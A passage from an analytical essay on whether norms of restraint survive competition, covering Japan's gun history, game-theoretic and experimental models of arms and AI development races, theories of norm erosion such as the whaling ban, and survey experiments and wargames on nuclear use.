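Japan is the best-known case of a society giving up a decisive weapon. Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, during a long series of civil wars, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. Warlords bought them because their enemies had them. The wars ended when Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his rivals in 1600 and founded the shogunate, a military government that ruled until 1868.

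In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan gave up guns and returned to swords. A farmer with a few weeks' training could shoot a samurai who had practised swordsmanship all his life, and Perrin thought the warrior class found this intolerable. The shogunate brought the gunsmiths under its control and ordered fewer and fewer guns. Perrin was writing during the nuclear arms race and wanted to show that a technically advanced country could choose to go backwards.

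Historians of Japan have objected to most of this. Conrad Totman criticised the book soon after it appeared, and in 2009 David Howell described in detail how common guns remained. Farmers kept them, under a system of registration and licences, to hunt and to drive boar and deer from their crops. Samurai armies kept their gunners, and schools of gunnery went on teaching. Like most governments, the shogunate wanted to know who had guns and to prevent rebellion, but it had no moral objection to firearms as such. After it suppressed a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, Japan had more than two centuries of almost unbroken peace, so its armies had little reason to improve their weapons.

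If the historians are right, Japan fits the competitive view better and is not an example of a norm leading a society to renounce useful weapons. Gun design stagnated after one side had defeated all the others and while the sea kept foreign armies away. When American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate and its domestic rivals rushed to buy modern artillery and rifles, and any distaste the samurai felt for guns did little to slow them. The case can't show that rivalry destroys norms, though, because there was probably no strong norm against guns in the first place.

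### How much future restraint needs

Game theory can describe more exactly when rivals can hold back. In a simple model, two states choose in every round whether to keep a restraint or break it. A state that breaks it alone gets a payoff of *T*, each gets *R* if both keep it, and each gets *P* if both break it. A state that keeps it alone gets the lowest payoff. A single round is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by breaking the restraint whatever the other does, so both break it and end up worse off than if both had kept it.

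Repetition can change the answer. Let each state hold back until the other breaks the restraint, and then break it in every round afterwards. With *d* again standing for the weight on the next round, holding back for ever is worth *R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *d*). Breaking the restraint now brings *T* once and *P* from then on, which adds up to *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good if

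*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the next round must count at least half as much as the present one. If a more powerful weapon raises *T* to 9, it must count at least three-quarters as much.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If the other side needs an extra round to discover the violation, the violator collects *T* twice before the punishment begins, and the condition applies to *d*² instead of *d*. The minimum *d* therefore rises to the square root of its old value, or about 0.71 for the weaker weapon and 0.87 for the stronger. By speeding up detection, inspection can support restraint even if inspectors cannot stop a violation.

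The weight *d* reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next round, so a government that expects to fall within the year has a low *d* even if its leaders are patient. Expected collapse therefore weakens restraint between competitors, because such a government has less to lose from future retaliation.

Even a high *d* only makes restraint possible. If each side expects the other to abandon restraint, both will abandon it at any value of *d*. A false alarm can also start the punishment as easily as a real violation, and with many states, one violation can set off a cascade. A norm could help by giving each side a reason to expect restraint from the other, an effect that the payoffs don't show.

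The game also assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. Suppose instead that a violation has a probability *w* of winning the contest outright, after which the violator enjoys *T* in every round and nobody can punish it. The requirement becomes

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / [(1 − *w*)(*T* − *P*)]

For *T* = 5, restraint becomes impossible once *w* reaches one half, because *d* would have to be at least 1. For *T* = 9, *w* only has to reach one quarter. The realist case is probably strongest here, with weapons that might end the rivalry at once. It is weak for weapons like poison gas, which can make a war worse without deciding it.

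### Races in which caution costs speed

A state in the repeated game either keeps a restraint or breaks it, but developers of a dangerous technology can also be more or less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which developers choose how careful to be. They focus on AI but say the model also suits other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

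Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

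The result depends on what the teams know. If they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each sets safety at *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1. If each knows only its own capability *x*, it sets safety at *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), also capped at 1, so only weak teams take risks. If every team's capability is known to all, the leading team needs only enough speed to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake it. Its safety then equals its lead divided by *e*, so a narrower lead makes the project more dangerous.

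The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* = 2:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In their model of a race to build AI, Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Adding teams usually increases the danger, and reducing enmity between them always lowers it. When capability matters little to winning and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own, but neither is safer than knowing none.

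This is compatible with the repeated game, in which information supports restraint, because the two models concern different facts about a rival. Knowing quickly whether the rival has broken a ban helps, but learning that it is only a few months behind may do harm.

The finding also depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, instead let the chance of winning rise with the size of the lead. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely. When rivals' capabilities become public, states may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut back on safety. The first effect is larger except in highly decisive races, so openness about capabilities is usually safer than each state knowing only its own.

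Mistaken beliefs can also drive a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the atomic bomb, where uncertainty about Germany's progress helped push the United States to put speed ahead of safety. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

In all of these models a disaster hurts the winner too, so even a selfish state has some reason to be careful, and that may be enough to restrain it if the danger is great enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which countries choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. The 15 percent is an assumption, and governments that believed the risk was much smaller might well race. But the argument counts against the idea that competition always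 favours going ahead.

### What people do in experiments

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race online in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Whoever was ahead when the race ended won a prize, but could then lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

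The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction came true. The clearest pattern appeared in a later, exploratory analysis. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is thinner than the title suggests. Players with a lead took fewer risks after both sides had played Safe, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

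In other experiments, players face a shared danger and are tempted to let others pay to prevent it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If a group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15, though in some groups the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20. Other groups were told only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips. Before buying, the players made nonbinding pledges.

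Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss. When the threshold was uncertain, 16 of 20 groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four had at least an 80 percent chance of it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. Nearly everyone who knew the threshold bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, while roughly four in five of those who did not know it bought fewer.

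Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then calculated how much uncertainty it takes for a player to gain by contributing less. Skipping one expensive chip saves €0.95, its price minus the €0.05 it would have paid back. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range *r* chips wide, skipping that chip also raises the chance of losing €15 by 1/*r*. Skipping therefore pays if 0.95 is more than 15/*r*, which is true when *r* is above about 15.8. The behaviour of another 500 students changed close to that point. When the range was 145 to 155, four groups in ten made themselves completely safe and the rest had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. Every group failed when the range was 140 to 160.

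These results suggest that self-interest can sustain restraint when everyone knows exactly where disaster begins, but not when each player can hope that one more step is harmless. This may help explain why clear lines, such as the one between nuclear and conventional weapons, are easier to keep than limits of degree. The analogy is loose because players in these games gained nothing from another's ruin.

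A single choice also gives players no chance to learn from one another. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play for ten rounds in groups of six. Of the groups told that the threshold for success was $120, 90 percent contributed at least that much, compared with 30 percent of groups told only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Other groups began with that wide range but learned halfway through that it had narrowed to $108–132. They contributed significantly more than the groups that stayed uncertain, and 70 percent reached $120, although with only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 70 and 30 percent could be due to chance. Cooperation that starts under great uncertainty can apparently recover, but only a fifth of these groups contributed the $132 that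 would have guaranteed success.

The broadest laboratory evidence concerns whether competition makes people behave worse in general. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to design their own online tests of this question and ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 participants. In one design, people could lie about how many puzzles they had solved, and those in the competitive version earned a bonus for reporting more than a rival. In another, people competed at moving sliders and then decided how much money to give to charity.

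On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.09 standard deviations, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If the scores follow a normal curve, a random person from the competitive version would behave worse than a random person from the other version about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect. Results varied between designs by more than chance can explain. Huber and colleagues calculate that a single design picked at random could plausibly give anything from a moderate harmful effect (−0.48) to a smaller beneficial one (0.31). They found no clear average effect in the half of the designs that other teams had rated higher for quality.

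The result from Huber and colleagues is evidence against the view that competition reliably dissolves moral restraint. But the stakes were small and the rivals were strangers, so it is weak evidence about how a government that fears defeat would act. It also does little to weaken the argument that competition selects for rivals with fewer scruples. The study measured how much competition changes the average person's behavior, whereas selection can work through a minority. If 95 of 100 rivals keep to a norm and the other five win by breaking it, the norm-breakers prevail even though average behavior has barely changed.

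## The view that norms hold only under certain conditions

If a few states can win by breaking a norm, the others must decide whether to keep following it. Some political scientists think this decision is partly predictable. Unlike Percy and Sandholtz, who argue that norms rarely die, they accept that norms sometimes fail, but they don't think competition alone explains the failures. They look at how other states react to the first violations, how the violators justify themselves, and how precise the norm is.

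### Unpunished violations

Panke and Petersohn (2012) argued that a norm starts to decline when a state actively breaks it and nobody punishes the violation. In their account, violations then multiply until non-compliance is the rule, and the norm is gone once states stop describing the new practice as non-compliance. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann 2013) summarises this argument, then disputes part of it.

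Punishment requires someone able and willing to punish, and a careful violator can reduce the willingness. In *How Norms Die*, the political scientists Tanisha Fazal and Seva Gunitsky describe how a norm can die slowly as states challenge it "at the edges". In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea, one part of Ukraine, whereas Iraq had tried to annex the whole of Kuwait. Russia also appealed to other norms, such as self-determination. Other governments responded with less force than the offence might have justified, which lowered the risk of a wider war but did little for the norm against conquest. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 fits their warning, although a stronger response in 2014 might not have prevented it.

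Fazal and Gunitsky also say that norms can change quickly when powerful states turn against a practice or a great war changes which states are most powerful. Colonial rule was normal for centuries and became intolerable soon after 1945, when both superpowers opposed it. A restraint norm that depends on one or two powerful supporters could presumably collapse just as fast.

Precision also affects how quickly a norm declines. A precise norm leaves little room for reinterpretation, so it is likely to disappear suddenly when its challengers are stronger and its environment is changing, while a vague norm can shrink gradually.

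*Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) added six case studies and found that opponents of a norm often try to change it by negotiation if it belongs to an international regime or organisation. If the norm has no such forum, they challenge it by breaking it. The relative strength of challengers and defenders matters in both settings. The finding suggests that institutional collapse could harm a norm that everyone still believes in, because states that would have argued for an exception may break the norm once the negotiating body is gone.

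The weak point of this account is the word "stronger". Scholars could measure strength beforehand by military power, trade or votes in an organisation, but these measures can give different results. If they judge strength by who won, the condition cannot explain the outcome.

### Disputing what a norm covers and disputing whether it binds

A government accused of breaking a norm can argue that the norm doesn't cover what it did or that the norm should not bind anyone. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann call the first argument applicatory contestation and the second justificatory contestation, or validity contestation in their later work. They expect only the second to weaken a norm.

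On this view, a norm exists mainly because the members of a group accept a shared obligation, and only secondarily because someone enforces it. A government that claims an exception, as in the American dispute over torture, still acknowledges the obligation. Its claim may even strengthen the norm, and so may condemnation by other states. But if a government rejects the obligation itself and enough others agree, the conduct no longer looks like a breach and nobody has grounds to object.

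Some disputes about how a norm applies are unavoidable, because nobody who drafts a rule can foresee every case. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect more of these disputes over vague norms than precise ones, and more over duties to act than duties to refrain. Most restraint norms are duties to refrain, so they should give governments less to argue about. They think disputes about application destroy a norm if they never end, and that constant violation also destroys it in time, because states stop trusting one another to keep it.

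Deitelhoff and Zimmermann illustrate the harmless kind of dispute with the responsibility to protect, which UN members adopted in 2005. Under this principle, a state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and other states must step in if it fails. Governments have argued over it in almost every crisis since. When Myanmar's military government refused foreign help after a cyclone in 2008, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, wanted to invoke the principle. Other governments refused, and it became clear in the argument that the principle does not cover natural disasters unless the government itself is responsible for massive harm. In 2009 a large majority in the UN General Assembly declined to reopen the 2005 text. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann infer that the norm was robust, but it is easier to agree on a principle that rarely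 forces anyone to act. By 2013 the Security Council had passed no resolution under it on the killing in Syria.

### How the whaling dispute changed

The dispute over the ban on commercial whaling is their example of one that became more radical. The International Whaling Commission, the body that sets catch limits, adopted a moratorium in 1982 with exceptions for scientific and aboriginal hunting. The United States threatened sanctions against countries that went on whaling, and by the end of the 1980s nobody was whaling commercially. Early disputes were about the exceptions. Japan, for example, worked hard to argue that its scientific whaling was legal.

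In the 1990s, countries began to argue over the whaling ban itself. Its supporters had presented it as a temporary measure while scientists worked out how many whales were left, but they blocked or delayed changes to it even after some populations, such as minke whales, no longer counted as endangered. Norway and Iceland argued that whales were a natural resource like any other. Several Caribbean and African states with little interest in whaling joined them because they objected to rich countries deciding what others could eat. In 2006, the pro-whaling states won a vote on a declaration against the ban, but they lacked the three-quarters majority needed to end it.

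Deitelhoff and Zimmermann blame this change on the campaigners' tactics and the commission's rules. Threats of sanctions and direct action against whaling ships caused a backlash that made whaling a matter of principle in countries where it no longer had much economic importance. The commission also had no body to settle disputes over what the rules meant, and neither side had enough votes to change them.

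American pressure produced compliance with the rule against whaling in the 1980s and then helped turn people against it. Panke and Petersohn's 2012 argument implies that defenders of a norm should punish violations, but the whaling case suggests that punishment can backfire if its targets think it unfair. Both could be right if perceived fairness determines whether punishment does more to strengthen a norm or to weaken it.

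By 2013, countries had not abandoned the ban on commercial whaling in the cascade that Panke and Petersohn's 2012 account would predict. Norway had resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Iceland in 2006, but together they took only 516 minke whales commercially in 2012. The whaling states concentrated on changing the International Whaling Commission's rules from inside, as Panke and Petersohn's 2016 study would predict for a norm with a negotiating forum. Demand for whale meat was also falling, so there was little competitive pressure to break the ban. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann nevertheless thought that decay was fairly likely without better institutions. Their warning proved partly right in 2019, when Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, though it stopped hunting in the Antarctic and no rush of other countries followed.

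### Fairness, power and law

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the distinction on six more cases in 2023. Four are contemporary: the prohibition of torture, the responsibility to protect, the whaling moratorium, and the duty to prosecute grave crimes that underlies the International Criminal Court. The two historical cases are the transatlantic slave trade and privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to capture enemy merchant vessels.

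In the contemporary cases, challengers moved on to attacking a norm's validity when they thought the institutions in charge of it followed unfair procedures. In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered instead. In both historical cases, a harmful practice lost acceptance, so superior power can support restraint as well as undermine it. Britain's campaign against the slave trade, for example, ended a profitable business that most states had long accepted.

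The difference may exist because the earlier disputes took place before there were standing international bodies whose fairness anyone could question. If so, the collapse of such bodies today might make power decisive again. This is a guess based on two cases, and other things also changed between the nineteenth and twenty-first centuries.

Legal status seems to matter less than whether someone can settle disputes. Lesch and Marxsen (2023) note in *Norm Contestation in the Law Against War* that most legal scholars don't regard the responsibility to protect as law, yet Deitelhoff and Zimmermann found it robust. The whaling ban was binding on states that had not objected to it, but its validity weakened. A court or commission can keep a dispute confined to the facts of a case. Lesch (2023) describes in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* how European human rights institutions made the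 norm against torture more precise in the 1960s and 1970s by working out a legal definition while dealing with violations by Greece and the United Kingdom.

### How expectations can unravel a norm

Many states keep a norm only if enough others do. A state may prefer a world without a certain weapon but refuse to be one of the few without it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled such choices in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks for that person, who then acts too.

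Suppose ten states observe a ban, and each will break it once a certain number of the others have. These thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The state with threshold 0 breaks the ban whatever the others do. That violation is enough for the state with threshold 1 to break it too, which is enough for the state with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have broken the ban.

If the second state's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and nothing else changes, the same state still breaks the ban first. But no other state is willing to be the second violator, so the other nine keep complying.

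| Thresholds of the ten states | Average threshold | States that defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 4 for every state | 4.0 | 0 |

Support measured before the crisis would have been almost the same for the groups in the top two rows. The group in the last row has the weakest average commitment, yet its ban holds completely because nobody is willing to break it first. Average support is therefore a poor guide to whether a norm will survive, and a norm's collapse doesn't show that few states believed in it.

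Surviving one violation is also weaker evidence of a norm's strength than it seems. In the middle group, one more breach by any state, for any reason, would bring the total to two. Both states with threshold 2 would then defect, and their defections would lead the rest to defect. A false report could have the same effect. If it convinced one of those two states that a second violation had already happened, that state would break the ban, and its breach would be the actual second violation.

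The arithmetic is also why the response to the first violation matters so much. If a credible penalty makes every state wait for one more violator, the thresholds in the top row become 1 to 10 and no state violates the norm first. A government that declares the norm void could lower the thresholds by making others less ashamed to violate it.

The model treats all violators alike, but real states don't. McKeown suggested in his work on torture that a norm can survive violations only if the states violating it lack moral authority. Carpenter replied on the blog Duck of Minerva that when a respected government breaks a norm, it might damage its own authority rather than the norm.

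Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, add that the variety of a norm's supporters matters. They compare supporters to the shares in an investment portfolio, which is safer if the shares don't all fall together. If the only states that backed a ban on war crimes were neighbours facing similar rebellions, one wave of revolt could lead them all to abandon it. A ban supported in different regions, and by armed groups and private organisations as well as governments, should lose fewer supporters to any single shock. But variety in how firmly states are committed can be dangerous, since the evenly spaced thresholds in the top row allow the cascade to run. A norm would be safest if its supporters had different interests but were all reluctant to be the first to abandon it.

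### Whether the conditions came before the outcomes

Such a theory is useful only if someone can apply it before knowing how a case ends. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's record is mixed. They warned about whaling before Japan's departure, but they used whaling and the responsibility to protect to illustrate their distinction, so those cases could not also test it. The difference between fairness in modern cases and power in historical ones looks more like a pattern Zimmermann and colleagues found than one they predicted.

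Panke and Petersohn's six cases are too few to cover every combination of conditions. Challengers can be stronger or weaker, the norm precise or vague, and the environment stable or changing, which makes eight combinations. Adding whether the norm has a negotiating forum makes sixteen. Failures are also scarce. Lesch and Marxsen observe that few norms have eroded, and that scholars have been announcing the death of the UN Charter's ban on the use of force since 1970.

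A deeper problem is deciding what kind of dispute a case is. Pratt (2019), in *From Norms to Normative Configurations*, points out that American officials who defended "enhanced interrogation" did not claim a right to torture, but said their methods were not torture. Defenders of private military contractors likewise deny that contractors are mercenaries, and defenders of drone strikes deny that targeted killing is assassination. The same facts can therefore confirm either theory, depending on how a scholar treats these denials. One who calls a case norm erosion has already rejected the defenders' claim, while one who takes the claim at face value will count the case as a dispute about application and expect the norm to stay robust.

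Lesch, who also worked on the 2023 book, and Marxsen concede part of this. The distinction assumes that each norm has a fixed core, but governments can present radical new claims as interpretations. Some have argued, for instance, that the right of self-defence permits attacks on remote future threats. If others accepted enough claims like that one, the ban on force would decompose in the way Chafetz and Pozen describe.

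An essay on Duck of Minerva contends that even outright rejection reaffirms that a norm exists, since governments don't bother to attack rules they can ignore. That may be true, but if both acceptance and rejection count as evidence that a norm survives, no dispute could ever show its decline. In 2025, *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* still listed the conditions for turning points among the subjects for future research.

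### What the history of weapons could refute

Despite these difficulties, the accounts make several predictions that could turn out to be false:

- After an open violation that nobody punishes, other states should begin to violate the norm too. If they have the means and a reason but still hold back, Panke and Petersohn's 2012 account is in trouble.
- A norm should suffer more when a violator openly rejects it than when the violator denies the act or claims an exception. Carpenter saw an uncomfortable implication here for campaigners who press governments to explain their secret killings, since an open claim of right might do more harm than a hypocritical denial.
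- When its challengers are stronger and conditions are changing fast, a precise ban should collapse outright. A vague one in a settled environment should only lose some of its scope.
- If a treaty or negotiating body fails, states that want to change the norm should turn from bargaining to violation.
- Supporters who face the same threat should abandon a norm at about the same time, and a norm with more varied supporters should lose them more slowly.
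- Collapse, when it comes, should often be sudden, and earlier levels of support should give little warning of it.

To test any of these fairly, a researcher would have to classify the norm and the dispute using evidence from before the outcome, and rule out other explanations, such as the organisational culture of the armed forces involved.

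## Would people refuse to use nuclear weapons when use would pay?

No US president since 1945 has clearly had to choose between a nuclear strike that was expected to bring victory and a refusal that would lead to the deaths of thousands of soldiers. Researchers therefore present hypothetical versions of this choice to the public and to officials in survey experiments, and study wargames in which officials played out a whole crisis. If a norm against nuclear use binds people, they should be willing to give something up to follow it, such as a better chance of destroying a target.

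### What Americans would trade

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino had Americans read an invented news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear weapon. The United States could attack it with conventional or nuclear weapons, and either attack would kill about the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 percent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance, depending on the version of the story.

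When the nuclear and conventional strikes were equally likely to work, about a fifth of people preferred the nuclear strike. That share rose as the conventional strike became less effective, reaching about half when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work. Those who still opposed it seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

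These results are hard to reconcile with a taboo. But about half of the respondents rejected a nuclear strike even when it would have doubled the chance of destroying a terrorist bomb factory, so something was restraining them.

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, gave respondents a much stronger reason to use nuclear weapons. They wanted to recreate the situation the United States had faced in 1945, according to Stanford News (2017). In their scenario, the United States was at war with Iran and could either continue a ground invasion, in which 20,000 American soldiers would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. More than half of the respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians. Sagan told The Harvard Crimson (2017) that the death toll made little difference, with about 60 percent approving of the strike at 100,000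 deaths and almost 60 percent at two million, which is a hundred Iranian civilians for every American soldier saved.

The Iran experiment tests the norm against killing civilians along with the norm against using nuclear weapons, so a person who chose the nuclear strike may have been rejecting either or both. Its main comparison also left out the option of settling for less than victory, as American presidents did in Korea and Vietnam. People who prefer a nuclear strike to a bloody invasion might still prefer a compromise to both.

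### Other countries, and other countries' bombs

Americans are not unusual in their willingness to use nuclear weapons. *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo* (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025) describes a version of the survey that Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. In the scenario, terrorists in Libya were preparing a chemical attack that would kill 3,000 people in the respondent's own capital. A conventional strike had a 45 percent chance of stopping them and a nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance, and each would kill 2,700 people. The French were as willing as Americans to use nuclear weapons, Israelis were at least as willing, and the British were less willing.

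*When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (Schwartz 2024) reports three experiments in the United States and one in India that varied which country used nuclear weapons. People approved of a nuclear strike by an ally or partner about as much as one by their own government, and they thought it no less moral. They approved less when the attacker was neither an ally nor a partner, but they also disapproved more of conventional attacks by such countries.

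Schwartz's finding bears on opinion abroad, one of Tannenwald's three sources of restraint. American officials expected allies to be appalled by a nuclear strike. NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper that Schwartz quotes, predicted more doubts in Western Europe than in the United States. If allied publics would tolerate the strike, a leader who understood this would have less to fear. The expectation of allied disapproval could still restrain leaders who hold it, even if it is wrong.

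Benoît Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland object that ordinary polls in France, Britain and the United States show much stronger opposition to nuclear use than these experiments do. Some of the gap may come from the experiments' invented news stories. In the Libya experiment, for example, participants were shown a headline that America's military chiefs thought a nuclear strike would double the chance of success. Sagan and Valentino reply that respondents are, if anything, too calm, because a real war would bring far more fear and anger.

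Battistelli and Farruggia suggest that polls record opinions people hold at a distance from any emergency, while experiments get closer to how they would feel in one. If that is right, polls are probably the better guide to whether voters would support a treaty in peacetime, and experiments to how they would react in a war. But experiments capture only a first reaction, and in a real crisis people would hear arguments from both sides.

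### Information that lowers support

Several researchers have tested the effect of such arguments. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery used the Iran scenario again and found that support for heavy bombing of the city fell when people were reminded of the legal and ethical rules against attacking civilians. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that vivid descriptions of what a nuclear explosion does to people also reduced support. In other experiments, information about environmental damage or signs that political leaders opposed a nuclear strike had similar effects.

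Lauren Sukin found that Americans and South Koreans became less willing to use nuclear weapons when the adversary signalled restraint, which also fits the repeated-game model. Most of them opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, even when that country had threatened to use its own. Schwartz considers this a relatively easy test of the norm, since Russia and North Korea could both retaliate with nuclear weapons.

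None of these studies found the near-total refusal that a taboo would produce. But they show that many people who approve of a nuclear strike haven't firmly decided it is acceptable, since a reminder or a description is enough to change their answer. Public support in a crisis would therefore depend heavily on who was speaking. A government that wanted to use nuclear weapons would talk about the soldiers it hoped to save, and would be unlikely to dwell on burns and radiation sickness.

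### When only the weapon differs

In most of these experiments, people compared a nuclear strike with one conventional alternative. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) offered a wider choice in *Too brutal for war*. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults to imagine that Japan was in conflict with China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and that the United States might bomb a munitions factory supplying the enemy's warships. Each person saw ten pairs of possible strikes, rated every strike from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 5 (strongly approve), and chose one from each pair.

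The researchers randomly varied the weapon, the target country, the chance of success (65 or 95 percent) and the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). This design, a conjoint experiment, lets them estimate how much each feature changes approval while the others stay the same.

| Change in the strike | Effect on approval (five-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Conventional to cyber | +0.06 |
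| Conventional to cluster munitions | −0.24 |
| Conventional to chemical | −0.73 |
| Conventional to biological | −0.76 |
| Conventional to nuclear | −0.91 |
| 65 to 95 percent chance of success | +0.18 |
| "Some" to "many" deaths | −0.33 |
| "Some" to "a massive amount" of deaths | −0.57 |

Switching from conventional to nuclear weapons thus lowered approval of a strike about five times as much as the better chance of success raised it. When a nuclear strike was likely to succeed and a non-nuclear one had only moderate odds, people chose the non-nuclear strike 76 percent of the time. Allison and colleagues describe casualties as the strongest influence, and 71 percent of respondents called them very important. In the table's estimates, though, switching from conventional to nuclear weapons had a larger effect than going from some deaths to a massive number.

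One problem is that "some" and "many" are vague, so people may picture more deaths from a nuclear strike than from a conventional strike with the same label. This may be why going from "some" deaths to "a massive amount" lowered approval of conventional strikes by 0.72 points but of nuclear strikes by only 0.30. But when both kinds of strike would kill "a massive amount" of people, approval was still 0.70 points lower for the nuclear one. Imagined deaths therefore probably explain some of the aversion, but not all of it.

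Fear of retaliation is another possible explanation, because China and Russia both have nuclear weapons. But respondents expected a counterattack after almost any strike. 87 percent thought China would respond to a conventional attack, and 88 percent to a chemical one. Allison and colleagues conclude that the likelihood of retaliation does not explain the aversion. However, they didn't ask how destructive the retaliation would be. Someone who expected retaliation in kind would have a purely selfish reason to choose a conventional strike over a nuclear one.

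This gap makes it hard to say why Americans look so much more restrained here than in the Iran experiment. The enemy could hit back with nuclear weapons, and people had several alternatives. The gain was only a better chance of destroying one factory in an ally's war, with no American lives explicitly at stake. Russia had also been making nuclear threats for almost a year. Any of these could have lowered support for nuclear use. The experiment is good evidence that people dislike nuclear weapons as such and will give up some military advantage to avoid using them, but it doesn't show whether they would accept losing 20,000 soldiers to do so.

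### Officials in wargames

Members of the public don't decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used declassified records of wargames to study people closer to the decision. Between 1958 and 1972, senior American officials and officers played out invented crises, some against opponents without nuclear weapons, and then discussed why they had acted as they did. They decided against launching nuclear weapons, and Pauly searched the transcripts for their reasons.

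Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, reports that players mentioned deterrence, meaning fear of retaliation, in 12 of the 26 games. They mentioned practicality, meaning they saw no military need for nuclear weapons, in nine, and damage to their reputation in eight. Ethical objections came up in only two or three games and fear of setting a precedent in one. Deterrence was the only reason recorded in five games and practicality in one, while the other reasons never appeared alone. Ludvik infers that if a taboo existed, most policymakers hardly shared it.

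That conclusion may be too strong, since Tannenwald would also count worries about reputation as an effect of the norm. Officials may also keep moral objections to themselves. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study of wargames at RAND in the 1950s, describes a staff many of whom had fled or lived through the horrors of the Second World War and did not think about nuclear war casually. Players in an official wargame had much the same reason to sound hard-headed as the scientists who wrote the 1966 Vietnam report. Their silence about ethics is therefore only weak evidence that they had no scruples, though it doesn't show that they had any.

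Ludvik also finds about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable. In a 1972 game called EPSILON, the players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in such a limited conflict and also worried about escalation. Pauly coded this as deterrence, but it could also count as practicality. Many scenarios are described in only a few words, so readers can't tell how tempting nuclear use was. If the "Poland crisis" in one game resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO stayed out altogether, the players' restraint needs no special explanation.

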